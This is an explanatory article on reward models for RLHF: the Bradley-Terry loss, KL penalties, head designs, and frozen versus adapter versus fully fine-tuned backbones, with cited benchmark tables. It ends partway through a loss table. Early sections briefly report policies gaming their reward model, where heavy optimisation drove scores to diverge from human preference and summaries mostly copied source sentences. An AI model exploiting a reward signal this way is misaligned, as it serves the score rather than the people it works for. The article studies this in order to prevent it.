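# Reward model architectures for RLHF and the preferences they can express

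## What a reward model is and how it is used

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score that estimates how much people would prefer that response. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to give answers that people like. Most reward models are language models too. Engineers replace the output layer with a small scoring layer and train the model on people's choices between pairs of responses. During RLHF, the score is used in place of human judgments because people don't read most of the language model's responses.

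### From human choices to a trained policy

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, the output earns a reward, and the training algorithm makes high-reward outputs more likely. In a video game the reward can be the game's score, but nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer or a good summary. People can recognise one, but not as fast as training requires. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used two million generated texts in each training run, while its largest set of human comparisons had about 60,000. A reward model is a network fitted to human judgements, and it supplies the rewards that people can't provide fast enough. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) had already shown that this works with Atari games and simulated robots. Human contractors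 judged less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and a reward model supplied the rest.

Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons rather than numerical scores because they found comparisons easier for people to provide in some domains and just as useful for learning. Ziegler and colleagues likewise found that people scoring text on an absolute scale could not make fine distinctions consistently.

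The usual procedure for language models became the one that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used for OpenAI's InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Contractors first wrote example answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3, a language model already trained on internet text, to imitate them. Next, for some 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of four yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, and the team fitted a reward model to those pairs. In the last step, the language model, now called the *policy*, answered another 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusted the policy to produce answers with higher scores. Contractors preferred the answers of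 an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable weights of a network) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

A well-known hazard of the last step is that a policy optimised for high scores drifts towards out-of-distribution text, meaning text unlike the limited sample the reward model was trained on. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) measured the effect by training summarisation policies against one reward model with increasing amounts of optimisation and asking people to judge the summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, until the scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

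The usual guard is a penalty for drifting from the *reference model*, the language model from which the policy started. Instead of the bare score $r(x,y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$, the policy maximises

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives this response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the reference model's probability for it, and $\beta$ sets how strongly drifting from the reference model is penalized. Suppose the policy has become twenty times as likely as the reference model to give some response. The logarithm is then about 3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the response loses 0.3 from its score. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, so the term is commonly called the "KL penalty". Stiennon and colleagues use it to keep the policy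 from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because their raters judged only style.

A reward model can also guide a policy's output without changing its weights. In *best-of-n sampling*, the policy draws n responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Each answer therefore requires n generations. Stiennon and colleagues used this method to compare their reward models with ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts word overlap with a human-written summary. As n grew, selecting by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner, and at a substantially lower rate of human approval, than selecting by any of the reward models.

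### The Bradley-Terry model and pairwise accuracy

People supply choices and a reward model returns numbers, so something has to connect the two. Nearly always it is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 as a method for ranking items from paired comparisons. It assumes that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

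The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that people prefer either response. A score gap of 0.7 means a 67% chance that they prefer the higher-scoring one, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Christiano and colleagues liken the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other. Fitting a reward model means finding the weights that make the recorded human choices as probable as possible.

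The formula rests on a strong assumption. Lambert writes in *Reward Modeling* that each item has a latent strength, and that the observed preferences are a noisy reflection of those strengths. The formula also assumes that mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap in strength grows. Christiano and colleagues thought their raters could slip on an easy pair as well as on a hard one, so they altered the formula to allow a 10% chance that a person answers at random.

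The standard measure of success is *pairwise accuracy*, the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Guessing gives 50%. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups, fitted reward models to four groups at a time and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for labelers whose choices were used in training and 69.6% for those left out. Both figures are close to the 72.6% rate at which the labelers agreed with each other. The reward model of Stiennon and colleagues, trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, matched people's choices 66.5% of the time, while two people matched each other 66.9% of the time. A score near the rate of human agreement is about the highest this measure can show. Pairwise accuracy also ignores the size of the gap between scores. A reward model that scores the preferred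 response 0.01 higher is counted as correct just like one that scores it 5 higher, although under the Bradley-Terry model the first gap means a nearly even chance that the response is preferred and the second means near certainty.

### Backbone, embedding and head

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that mix in information from other positions in the text. In an ordinary language model, a final "unembedding" layer converts the last vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine the next token. To build a reward model, developers replace the unembedding layer with a *head*, a small layer that returns one number. The rest of the pretrained language model is the *backbone*, and the vector it computes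 for a prompt and response is the *embedding*.

The simplest head is linear. It multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y) + b$$

Here $h(x,y)$ is the embedding, $w$ is the weight vector and $b$ is the constant. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents essentially this design as the basic reward model. The head has far fewer parameters than the rest of the model. For example, *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds a reward model on a four-billion-parameter backbone whose embedding has 2,560 numbers, so a linear head on it would have 2,561 parameters.

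The backbone computes a vector at every position, but the head normally uses only the last one. This is because the causal mask lets each position receive information only from itself and earlier positions, so the vector at the first word of a response contains nothing about how the response ends. Only the vector at the final token, usually a special end-of-text marker, can draw on the whole prompt and response. Yang and colleagues also tried averaging the vectors over a response and combining the first with the last, but kept the last alone. Even the last vector may not summarize the text fully, since pretraining shaped it for predicting the next token, not for judging quality. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports that standard reward models' scores are largely incoherent at intermediate tokens and become meaningful only near the end.

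OpenAI developed the design over about three years. Ziegler and colleagues started from GPT-2, with 774 million parameters, and initialised the reward model as a random linear function of its final embedding. They had people pick the best of four texts. About 5,000 such choices were enough to teach a style. For summarisation, 60,000 choices produced policies that mostly copied sentences from the source, perhaps because raters used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues started from a model already trained to write summaries, added a randomly initialised linear head and switched to choices between two summaries. InstructGPT applied the same method to general instructions. Ouyang and colleagues kept the reward model at six billion parameters even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save computation and partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward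 model could be unstable. According to Lambert, a small linear head on a language model is still the default in open software.

### Where trained reward models are used now

RLHF once accounted for most of the interest in *post-training*, which is everything developers do to a language model after it has learned to predict text, but it is now one part among several. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook revised in November 2026, Lambert (2026) describes modern post-training as a mix of instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Verifiable rewards come from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution. They need no model of human preference, but they cover only questions that have a checkable answer. RLHF is the dominant method for preference tuning, which Lambert describes as largely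 about style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

Developers have alternatives to a scalar reward model. They can prompt a general language model to judge in writing which of two responses is better, or have it grade a response against a rubric, a list of criteria written for the particular prompt. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the preference comparisons.

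Trained reward models remain in use largely because they are fast. A judge that writes its verdict has to generate it token by token, while a scalar reward model needs only one pass through the network for each response. That difference adds up when a system scores many candidates. Yang and colleagues list the current uses as ranking, reranking, selection at the time of answering and policy training, and they use their own reward model in a form of reinforcement learning that scores a group of responses to each prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting the internals of reward models, lists several as production models. Skywork-Reward has a single scalar head, while ArmoRM and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward return several scores for different qualities of a response. These models are all published. It is harder to know what the largest companies run internally, and Lambert remarks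 that cutting-edge work in this area often stays hidden inside them.

### What it means for a design to be expressive

A reward model can fail to match people's preferences because no setting of its weights would match them, or because training did not find one that would. Expressiveness concerns only the first kind of failure. A design's expressiveness is the set of preference patterns it can reproduce with some setting of its weights, even if no realistic amount of data would let training find that setting.

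A deliberately simple reward model could use the length of the response as its entire embedding, with a linear head on top. Depending on the sign of its weight, it would rank either longer or shorter responses higher. No weight would rank a medium-length response above both a very short one and a very long one, so if people prefer medium-length responses, training on more comparisons will not help. A head that can compute a curve with a peak can express this preference, but with only ten comparisons the model may still put the peak in the wrong place, in which case it needs more data.

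Deep learning theory routinely separates what a network can represent from whether training finds a good solution and whether that solution holds up on new data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the subject, treats the first as a question to settle before considering training. In practice, the three are hard to separate. Stiennon and colleagues attributed their reward model's imperfections to both limited capacity and a small, narrow set of comparisons. They also trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8%. A larger backbone also starts with better embeddings from pretraining and may learn more from the same comparisons, so the gain from model size does not prove that the smaller models could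 not express what the labelers wanted.

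## Choosing the head and how much of the model to train

After picking a backbone, the designer of a reward model has to choose a head and decide how much of the backbone to train. These decisions interact because a head can only use information that the embedding holds in some form, and the embedding changes only if the backbone does. Training more of the model therefore widens the range of preferences it can express, but it also takes more data and compute and can make the model worse on text unlike its training examples.

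### Four options and their sizes

The option that trains the fewest parameters is a *frozen-feature reward model*, which trains only the head and leaves the pretrained backbone unchanged. In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, Cho and Sun (2026) built one on Gemma-2B, a Google language model with over two billion parameters. Gemma-2B's embedding has 2,048 numbers, so a linear head has 2,049 trainable parameters, one weight per number plus a bias.

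A nonlinear head inserts one or more layers between the embedding and the score. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and applies a fixed function, the *activation function*, to each resulting number. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. A small network of this kind is called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. An MLP head with one intermediate layer of 1,024 units has about 2.1 million parameters on Gemma-2B.

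A *low-rank adapter* (LoRA) leaves the pretrained weight matrices alone and learns a small correction to some of them. In place of a matrix $W$ the model uses

$$W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

Here $B$ is a tall matrix with $r$ columns, $A$ is a wide matrix with $r$ rows, and the constant $\alpha$ sets the scale of the correction. The rank $r$ is small, often between 1 and 32. If $W$ is 2,048 by 2,048, full fine-tuning trains all 4.2 million of its weights, while an adapter of rank 8 trains 32,768. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model begins as a copy of the pretrained one. After training, engineers can add the correction to $W$ once, and the reward model then runs as fast as any other of its size.

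The last option, *full fine-tuning*, trains every weight of the backbone together with the head.

| Option | Trainable parameters on Gemma-2B |
|---|---|
| Linear head, frozen backbone | 2,049 |
| MLP head with 1,024 units, frozen backbone | about 2.1 million |
| Rank-8 adapters on the attention matrices of the last block | 102,400, plus the head |
| Full fine-tuning | over 2 billion |

Parameter counts are a poor guide to expressiveness. The MLP head in the table has about twenty times as many trainable parameters as the adapters, but it can only recombine the 2,048 numbers that the frozen backbone outputs. If the backbone dropped some detail of the response, the head cannot recover it. The adapters change the computation that produces those numbers.

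Freezing the backbone saves time because the embeddings never change, so a developer can compute them once, store them and train any number of heads on them. *Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen et al., 2025) measured the saving on 10,000 training examples. Training and testing a three-layer MLP on Gemma-2B embeddings took 28 seconds on a CPU, while doing the same for Gemma-2B itself with rank-8 adapters took 4,755 seconds on a Tesla V100 GPU. The saving in evaluation is larger still. A best-of-500 experiment on 2,000 prompts involves a million responses. Running it for three language models and two datasets takes six million passes through the backbone, or over 100 GPU-hours for a reward model of Gemma-2B's size. Scoring a million stored embeddings typically takes less than a minute.

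Sun and colleagues also point out that a language model already computes embeddings as it generates text, so a head that reads them adds almost no computation. This holds when the policy and the backbone are the same fixed model. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights and therefore its embeddings, so this approach suits best-of-n sampling better than policy training.

### What the head reads

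The usual head reads a single vector, the final layer's at the last token. Some recent designs take in more.

*IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model for the questions that peer reviewers ask about scientific papers. Experts marked 572 pairs of questions and papers yes or no on three qualities: whether the question takes effort to answer, rests on evidence from the paper, and concerns the paper's actual content. The reward model, IntelliReward, predicts these marks from the hidden states of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, with a separate head for each quality. Pooling the vectors of the last 50 tokens into one vector raised average accuracy from 62% to 65% with MLP heads on a frozen backbone, and from 69% to 72% with a more elaborate head. Pooling 128 tokens gave 71% with that head. The test portion of the 572 pairs is small, so gains of this size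 may depend on a few questions.

SWIFT, a design by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, reads every layer at every token. For token $t$ it strings the vectors from all layers together into one long vector $h_t$, and a linear map turns $h_t$ into two numbers. One is a reward $r_t$ for that token. The other goes through the logistic function and becomes a weight $g_t$ between 0 and 1. The score of the whole response is the weighted average

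$$R = \frac{\sum_t g_t\, r_t}{\sum_t g_t}$$

so the model can learn to ignore tokens that have no bearing on quality. The backbone is the language model that wrote the response, and it stays frozen. Depending on its size, SWIFT trains between 180,000 and 300,000 parameters, less than 0.005% as many as the reward models that Guo and colleagues compared it with.

A preliminary test had suggested that such a small model could work. The team averaged the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B over each of its solutions to math problems, compressed the average to 50 numbers and fitted a linear classifier. The classifier distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones about 80% of the time at every layer. The team then trained SWIFT on 6,000 questions per dataset, with eight solutions to each, and used it for best-of-n sampling with three language models and with 4, 16 and 64 candidates. On MATH, a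 dataset of competition problems, the solutions SWIFT picked were correct 57.5% of the time on average, compared with 52.9% for the strongest of six open reward models, an eight-billion-parameter Skywork model.

SWIFT had trained on problems from the same dataset, which could explain its lead. To check this, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned EurusRM-7B, one of the models it was compared with, on the same problems and solutions, and it still reached only 51.1%. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the fine-tuned EurusRM-7B nearly matched SWIFT, with 88.4% against 89.0%. These are strong results for a frozen backbone, but the training labels recorded whether an answer was correct, not whether people liked it. A language model's hidden states plausibly carry some information about its confidence in its own solution. SWIFT's results don't show whether how much a person would like the answer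 can be read from them as easily.

### Linear or nonlinear

The shape of the head should matter more when the backbone is frozen. A linear head on a frozen backbone cannot produce certain rankings, whatever its weights, but a nonlinear head can produce some of them. Training the backbone can change the embedding so that a linear head is enough.

The most detailed comparison comes from reward models that judge answers about images. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, put heads of one to five layers on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an Alibaba model that takes images and text, using a default training set of about 200,000 preference pairs. They measured accuracy on two public test sets:

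| Layers in the head | Activation function | VL-Reward Bench (%) | MM-RLHF-Reward Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 71.2 | 87.1 |
| 2 | none | 71.7 | 90.0 |
| 2 | Tanh | 74.8 | 90.1 |
| 2 | SiLU | 76.5 | 92.9 |
| 3 | SiLU | 71.4 | 90.6 |
| 4 | SiLU | 69.1 | 88.2 |
| 5 | SiLU | 73.5 | 88.8 |

Zhang and colleagues chose two layers with SiLU, a smoothed version of ReLU, which beat a linear head by five to six points on both tests. The source of this gain is less clear. Two layers with no activation function between them are still a linear function of the embedding, because multiplying by two matrices in turn is the same as multiplying by their product. The heads in the first two rows of the table can therefore express exactly the same scores, yet their results differ by 2.9 points on the second test. The four-layer head can express nearly everything the two-layer head can, but it did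 worse than the linear head on the first test. Differences like these must come from how training went, and with only one result per design, we can't tell how much of the winning head's lead also comes from training.

Sharma and colleagues' ablation varies the head and the backbone separately. Their transformer head cuts the pooled vector of 2,880 numbers into a short sequence of segments. A few transformer layers combine information across the segments, and a small network then produces the output. With 50-token pooling and a frozen backbone, this head reached 72%, compared with 65% for an MLP. Training the backbone as well added two points for the MLP and one for the transformer head. The choice of head mattered far more here than whether the backbone was frozen. However, a few hundred labelled questions is very little data for retraining a 20-billion-parameter model, and with a larger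 dataset, training the backbone might have mattered more than the head.

For ordinary text preferences, the case for a nonlinear head is weaker. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) compares linear and nonlinear heads on reward models with trainable backbones, using RewardBench, a public collection of comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning. After training on 400,000 comparisons, the linear head led by 79.5% to 77.6% with a Mistral 7B backbone and by 71.5% to 70.8% with Gemma-2B. With 40,000 comparisons, the results were mixed. On Gemma-2B, the linear head led by 69.5% to 66.8% under one training method and trailed by 61.7% to 66.6% under another. If the backbone is going to be trained anyway, a linear head is a reasonable default, and an MLP is easy to test against it.

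### From 8,000 to 400,000 comparisons

Yang and colleagues also give the clearest comparison of freezing and training as data grows. Their models are from 2024 and small by present standards, so the pattern matters more than the exact figures. They fitted reward models on Gemma-2B to comparisons from the Unified-Feedback dataset and tested them on 8,000 held-out comparisons from the same dataset. They also tested them out of distribution on HHH-Alignment, which has comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench, which has human judgements of chatbot answers.

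| Training comparisons | Reward model | Unified-Feedback (%) | HHH-Alignment (%) | MT-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Tuned | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | Tuned, with text-generation penalty | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Tuned | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Tuned, with text-generation penalty | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
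| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Tuned | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Tuned, with text-generation penalty | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

The "tuned" models used adapters of rank 32, so this is a comparison of freezing with LoRA. Full fine-tuning played no part in it.

On familiar data, training on fifty times as many comparisons raises the frozen model's accuracy by only 1.6 points, while the tuned model gains six. On unfamiliar data, when both are trained on 8,000 comparisons, the frozen model leads on HHH-Alignment by 68.8% to 65.1% and is practically tied with the tuned model on MT-Bench. At 40,000 comparisons, the tuned model is ahead on all three tests.

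A known statistical result helps to explain the frozen model's plateau. If people's true scores are a linear function of $d$ fixed features, and a developer estimates the weights from $n$ comparisons, the best achievable error shrinks in proportion to $d/n$ (cited in Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025, *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*). The error here is the average squared mistake in the score gap between two responses. For Gemma-2B's 2,048 features, the ratio is about 0.26 with 8,000 comparisons, 0.05 with 40,000 and 0.005 with 400,000. These ratios are not error rates, because they omit the constant of proportionality, but the trend indicates that a linear head has learned most of what it can somewhere in the tens of thousands of comparisons. The remaining error comes from the mismatch between the features and the preferences, which more comparisons cannot reduce.

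Yao and colleagues add that a linear head needs fewer comparisons if only a few features matter. When only $k$ of the $d$ weights differ from zero, the best achievable error scales as $k \log(d/k)/n$. With 50 relevant features out of 2,048, the numerator falls from 2,048 to about 186. Developers don't need to know in advance which features matter, because a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values pushes most weights to zero and comes close to the optimal rate under mild conditions on the data. This penalty is therefore worth trying when fitting a linear head to a few thousand comparisons.

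It is unclear how strongly the plateau in Yang and colleagues' table counts against frozen features, because the paper gives conflicting descriptions of the frozen model's head. The main text describes it as nonlinear, while an appendix states that all the baseline models had linear heads. If the head was nonlinear, the embedding itself was probably the bottleneck, but if it was linear, a better head on the same embedding might have improved the results.

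Cho and Sun saw a similar plateau with their 2,049-parameter model. They trained it on 32,000 comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of conversations. They used *differential privacy*, which adds random noise during training so that nobody can infer from the finished model whether a particular conversation was in the data. Accuracy on held-out comparisons was 58.9% under the strictest privacy setting and 59.7% under the loosest. Since reducing the noise hardly helped, Cho and Sun suggest that the frozen features limit accuracy. They may be right, but they did not train an unfrozen reward model on the same data. They also limited each text to 256 tokens, which could by itself lower accuracy.

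### Why tuning can hurt on unfamiliar text

The tuned model did worse than the frozen one on HHH-Alignment at 8,000 comparisons, even though it can express everything the frozen one can. Yang and colleagues attribute this to *feature distortion*, which Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues had found in image classifiers in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022). Averaged over ten pairs of datasets, accuracy on familiar images was 85% with full fine-tuning and 83% when only a linear head was trained. On unfamiliar images, it was 59% with full fine-tuning and 66% with the linear head alone.

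The mechanism appears in a model with three adjustable numbers, $b_1$, $b_2$ and $v$. The input is a pair $(x_1, x_2)$, the backbone computes a single feature $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, and the head multiplies that feature by $v$. Pretraining has left $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, and the right answer is always $2x_1 + 2x_2$, so the feature is already correct and the head only has to learn $v = 2$. Now suppose that $x_2$ is zero in every training example.

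With a frozen backbone, training finds $v = 2$, and the model is right on all inputs, including those where $x_2$ is not zero. Fine-tuning adjusts $v$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ together. $b_2$ never changes, because $x_2$ is zero throughout the training data and so $b_2$ has no effect on the training error. $v$ and $b_1$ grow until $v \cdot b_1 = 2$. If the head starts at zero and the steps are small, this happens at about $v = 1.25$ and $b_1 = 1.6$. The model then fits the training data perfectly, but it predicts $1.25x_2$ where the answer is $2x_2$, because the head has adapted to a feature that changed only for inputs like those in the training data.

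The result that Kumar and colleagues prove holds even for a head that starts at zero and for infinitely small training steps, because the harm comes from features changing in some directions and not in others. It therefore does not require an untrained head that sends large, arbitrary gradients into good features. Stopping early does not prevent the harm either. In the example, $v$ rises from 0 to 1.25 and is too small the whole way.

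Training the head first does help. If fine-tuning starts from $v = 2$, the training error is already zero, so the weights don't change. On the image datasets, training a linear head and then the whole network changed the features ten to a hundred times less than ordinary fine-tuning. It beat ordinary fine-tuning by about 1 point on familiar images and 10 points on unfamiliar ones. Training the linear head first takes little extra compute.

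The argument depends on good pretrained features and a large difference between training and test data. When Kumar and colleagues used an older image model with weaker features, or a test set very close to the training set, fine-tuning could do better on the new data too. Both conditions may hold for a reward model, because language models already have useful features and reinforcement learning steadily moves the policy away from the text that people judged. But there is less direct evidence of distortion in reward models than in image models. In Yang and colleagues' table, the effect appears in only one test, at one data size, and it disappears with 40,000 comparisons.

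Yang and colleagues chose a different remedy. Their reward model keeps the original unembedding layer next to the new scoring head, and both read the same embedding. During training the model has two jobs: to score the preferred response higher, and to remain able to write text. The overall loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{text}}$$

In the version that worked best, $L_{\text{text}}$ falls when the model assigns a higher probability to the preferred responses. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.01, or 0.001 with a linear head. To derive the penalty, the team imagined an adversarial policy that seeks high scores while the reward model trains. They showed that, under certain assumptions, guarding against this policy adds a text-generation term to the loss.

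The penalised models have the highest accuracy in every column of the table at each data size. The biggest gain is on HHH-Alignment with 40,000 comparisons, from 70.3% to 78.7%. The penalty also improved a fully fine-tuned reward model. With Llama-3-8B and one of the largest open preference datasets, the penalised model scored 87.0% on RewardBench, against 84.7% for an earlier model with the same backbone and training data. Protecting old features may not fully explain these gains. With 8,000 comparisons, the penalty raised accuracy on familiar data by 2.9 points, plausibly because learning to write the preferred responses teaches the backbone something about what people prefer.

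### Small datasets and noisy labels

Sun and colleagues examined when a frozen backbone is good enough. They took prompts from the Helpful and Harmless parts of HH-RLHF, had language models write ten responses to each, and created between 500 and 10,000 labelled pairs. About 5% of the labels were wrong in the cleanest setting and about 45%, close to random, in the noisiest. They compared reward models made by tuning GPT-2 and Gemma-2B with two models that read frozen Gemma-2B embeddings: a small MLP and LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees.

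The frozen models beat the tuned GPT-2 in every setting. They matched or beat the tuned Gemma-2B when labels were few or very noisy, and their results varied less from run to run. On the Harmless data, they performed about as well as the tuned Gemma-2B in every setting. On the Helpful data, the tuned Gemma-2B improved more with additional and cleaner labels and overtook them. One plausible reason for the difference is that harmlessness often depends on whether the model refused, which is easy to detect from an embedding, while helpfulness depends on many details of the answer.

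The study's results carry over to human preferences only to a limited extent, because its labels came from existing reward models rather than people, with errors added artificially and concentrated on pairs of similar quality. It is also a position paper, written to recommend embeddings as a basis for research. The effect of noise is still plausible, since a model with two billion adjustable weights has more room to memorise wrong labels than a small head does. Yang and colleagues cite earlier estimates that 20 to 30% of labels in human preference data are noise, which is well above the level in the cleanest of Sun and colleagues' settings and below the 40 to 45% at which frozen models did best by comparison.

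### Adapters against full fine-tuning

If the backbone will be trained, the remaining choice is between adapters and full fine-tuning. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sidahmed, Phatale et al., 2024) compared the two for reward models built on Google's PaLM 2. The adapters were attached to the attention matrices, so less than 0.1% of the model's parameters were trained. On the largest version tested, adapters scored 78.7% on harmlessness comparisons and full fine-tuning scored 76.6%. Adapters were one point ahead on summaries, one point behind on helpfulness and about a point behind on a phone-operation task. On the smallest version, they trailed by one to two points on the three text tasks.

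Adapter rank made no consistent difference. On harmlessness, ranks 1, 4, 8 and 16 gave 76.0%, 78.7%, 79.1% and 75.0%. These differences between near-identical set-ups are larger than most of the gaps between adapters and full fine-tuning, so the two methods probably performed about equally well. Adapters more clearly saved memory and time, needing between 43% and 74% of the peak memory of full fine-tuning and training 1.15 to 1.9 times as fast.

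Such results can easily mislead, as a comparison from October 2026 shows. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 400 million parameters to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. This task differs from scoring responses, but it also uses a new head on a pretrained backbone. They ran each design up to 15 times. With conventional learning rates (the size of each training step), full fine-tuning beat rank-16 adapters by two to three points. They then used the same search procedure to find the best learning rate for each method, on a model that reads text in both directions. Adapters now scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, which met the standard of equivalence they had set beforehand.

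About three-quarters of the change came from the adapters, which gained 1.9 points while full fine-tuning lost 0.6. The best learning rate was a quarter of the conventional one for both methods, but adapters were far more sensitive to a bad choice. At five times the conventional rate, their accuracy on validation data fell to 68%, compared with 83% for full fine-tuning. Alderete and colleagues did not repeat the search for their *decoder*, the left-to-right kind of model that most reward models use, so the original gap of almost three points has not been rechecked for that model.

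Classifiers that are equally accurate on familiar data can behave differently on other data, and neither method protected these classifiers from a change of data. On data like their own, they all outscored or came within a point of a general eight-billion-parameter model that was prompted but not specially trained. On a set of artificial jailbreak prompts, they scored between 54% and 70%, while the prompted model scored between 73% and 78%. They also flagged between 27% and 66% of harmless prompts that merely looked dangerous, compared with 2% to 3% for the prompted model.

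### A rule for choosing

The evidence supports a fairly simple rule, with the caution that its thresholds come mostly from Gemma-2B and would move with a better backbone.

A frozen backbone is the sensible first choice with fewer than about 10,000 comparisons, or with labels so noisy that about 40% are wrong. If the head is linear, a penalty that pushes most weights to zero makes better use of scarce data. A frozen backbone also makes sense with more data if the backbone already represents the property being scored well, as SWIFT found with mathematical correctness, or if the system has to score very many candidates with little compute.

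With at least a few tens of thousands of reasonably clean comparisons, developers should train the backbone. Adapters require less memory than full fine-tuning and usually perform as well or nearly as well, if the developer searches for a good learning rate. Yang and colleagues' two-billion-parameter model took about 30 GPU-hours to train with adapters on 40,000 comparisons, and their seven-billion-parameter model took about 94. Many groups could therefore try several rates, though each one adds another training run. Full fine-tuning justifies its extra memory use when the backbone is small or the dataset has hundreds of thousands of comparisons, but even then developers should compare it with adapters.

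The expected distribution shift matters more for the choice of training method than for how much of the model to train. Ordinary fine-tuning is enough for a reward model that will only rank text like its training data. A reward model used to train a policy with reinforcement learning will have to score unfamiliar text, so the developer should add a text-generation penalty or train the head before the backbone, and choose between candidates by their accuracy on comparisons from a different source than the training data. Training the head first is worthwhile in either case, because it takes seconds on stored embeddings and provides both a starting point for fine-tuning and a baseline for measuring what training the backbone adds.

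## Fitting the scores to pairwise choices

Designers train most reward models with the same *loss function*, whichever weights they choose to train. A loss function is a formula whose value is high when the scores disagree with people's choices and low when they agree. Training changes the weights in small steps that lower this value. The usual loss follows directly from the Bradley-Terry model. It is easy to minimise for a linear head on a frozen backbone, but training is much less predictable when the backbone changes too.

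### The loss and its gradient

Suppose there are $n$ comparisons, and in comparison $i$ a person chose response $y_i^+$ over $y_i^-$ for prompt $x_i$. Write $\Delta_i = r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_i,y_i^-)$ for the gap between the two scores. Under the Bradley-Terry model the probability of this choice is $\sigma(\Delta_i)$, and if the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. *Maximum likelihood* means finding the weights that make this product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without moving the maximum, and a minus sign turns the task into minimisation:

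$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log \sigma(\Delta_i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-\Delta_i}\right)$$

Papers on RLHF use both forms, which Lambert shows to be equivalent.

The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way:

$$\nabla L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bigl(1-\sigma(\Delta_i)\bigr)\bigl(\nabla r(x_i,y_i^+) - \nabla r(x_i,y_i^-)\bigr)$$

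Each step raises the score of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The factor $1-\sigma(\Delta_i)$ is the probability the reward model assigned to the person choosing the rejected response, and it weights the pair's contribution to the step.

| Gap | Predicted probability of the recorded choice | Loss | Weight of the pair in the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
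| 0.7 | 0.668 | 0.403 | 0.332 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 3.049 | 0.953 |

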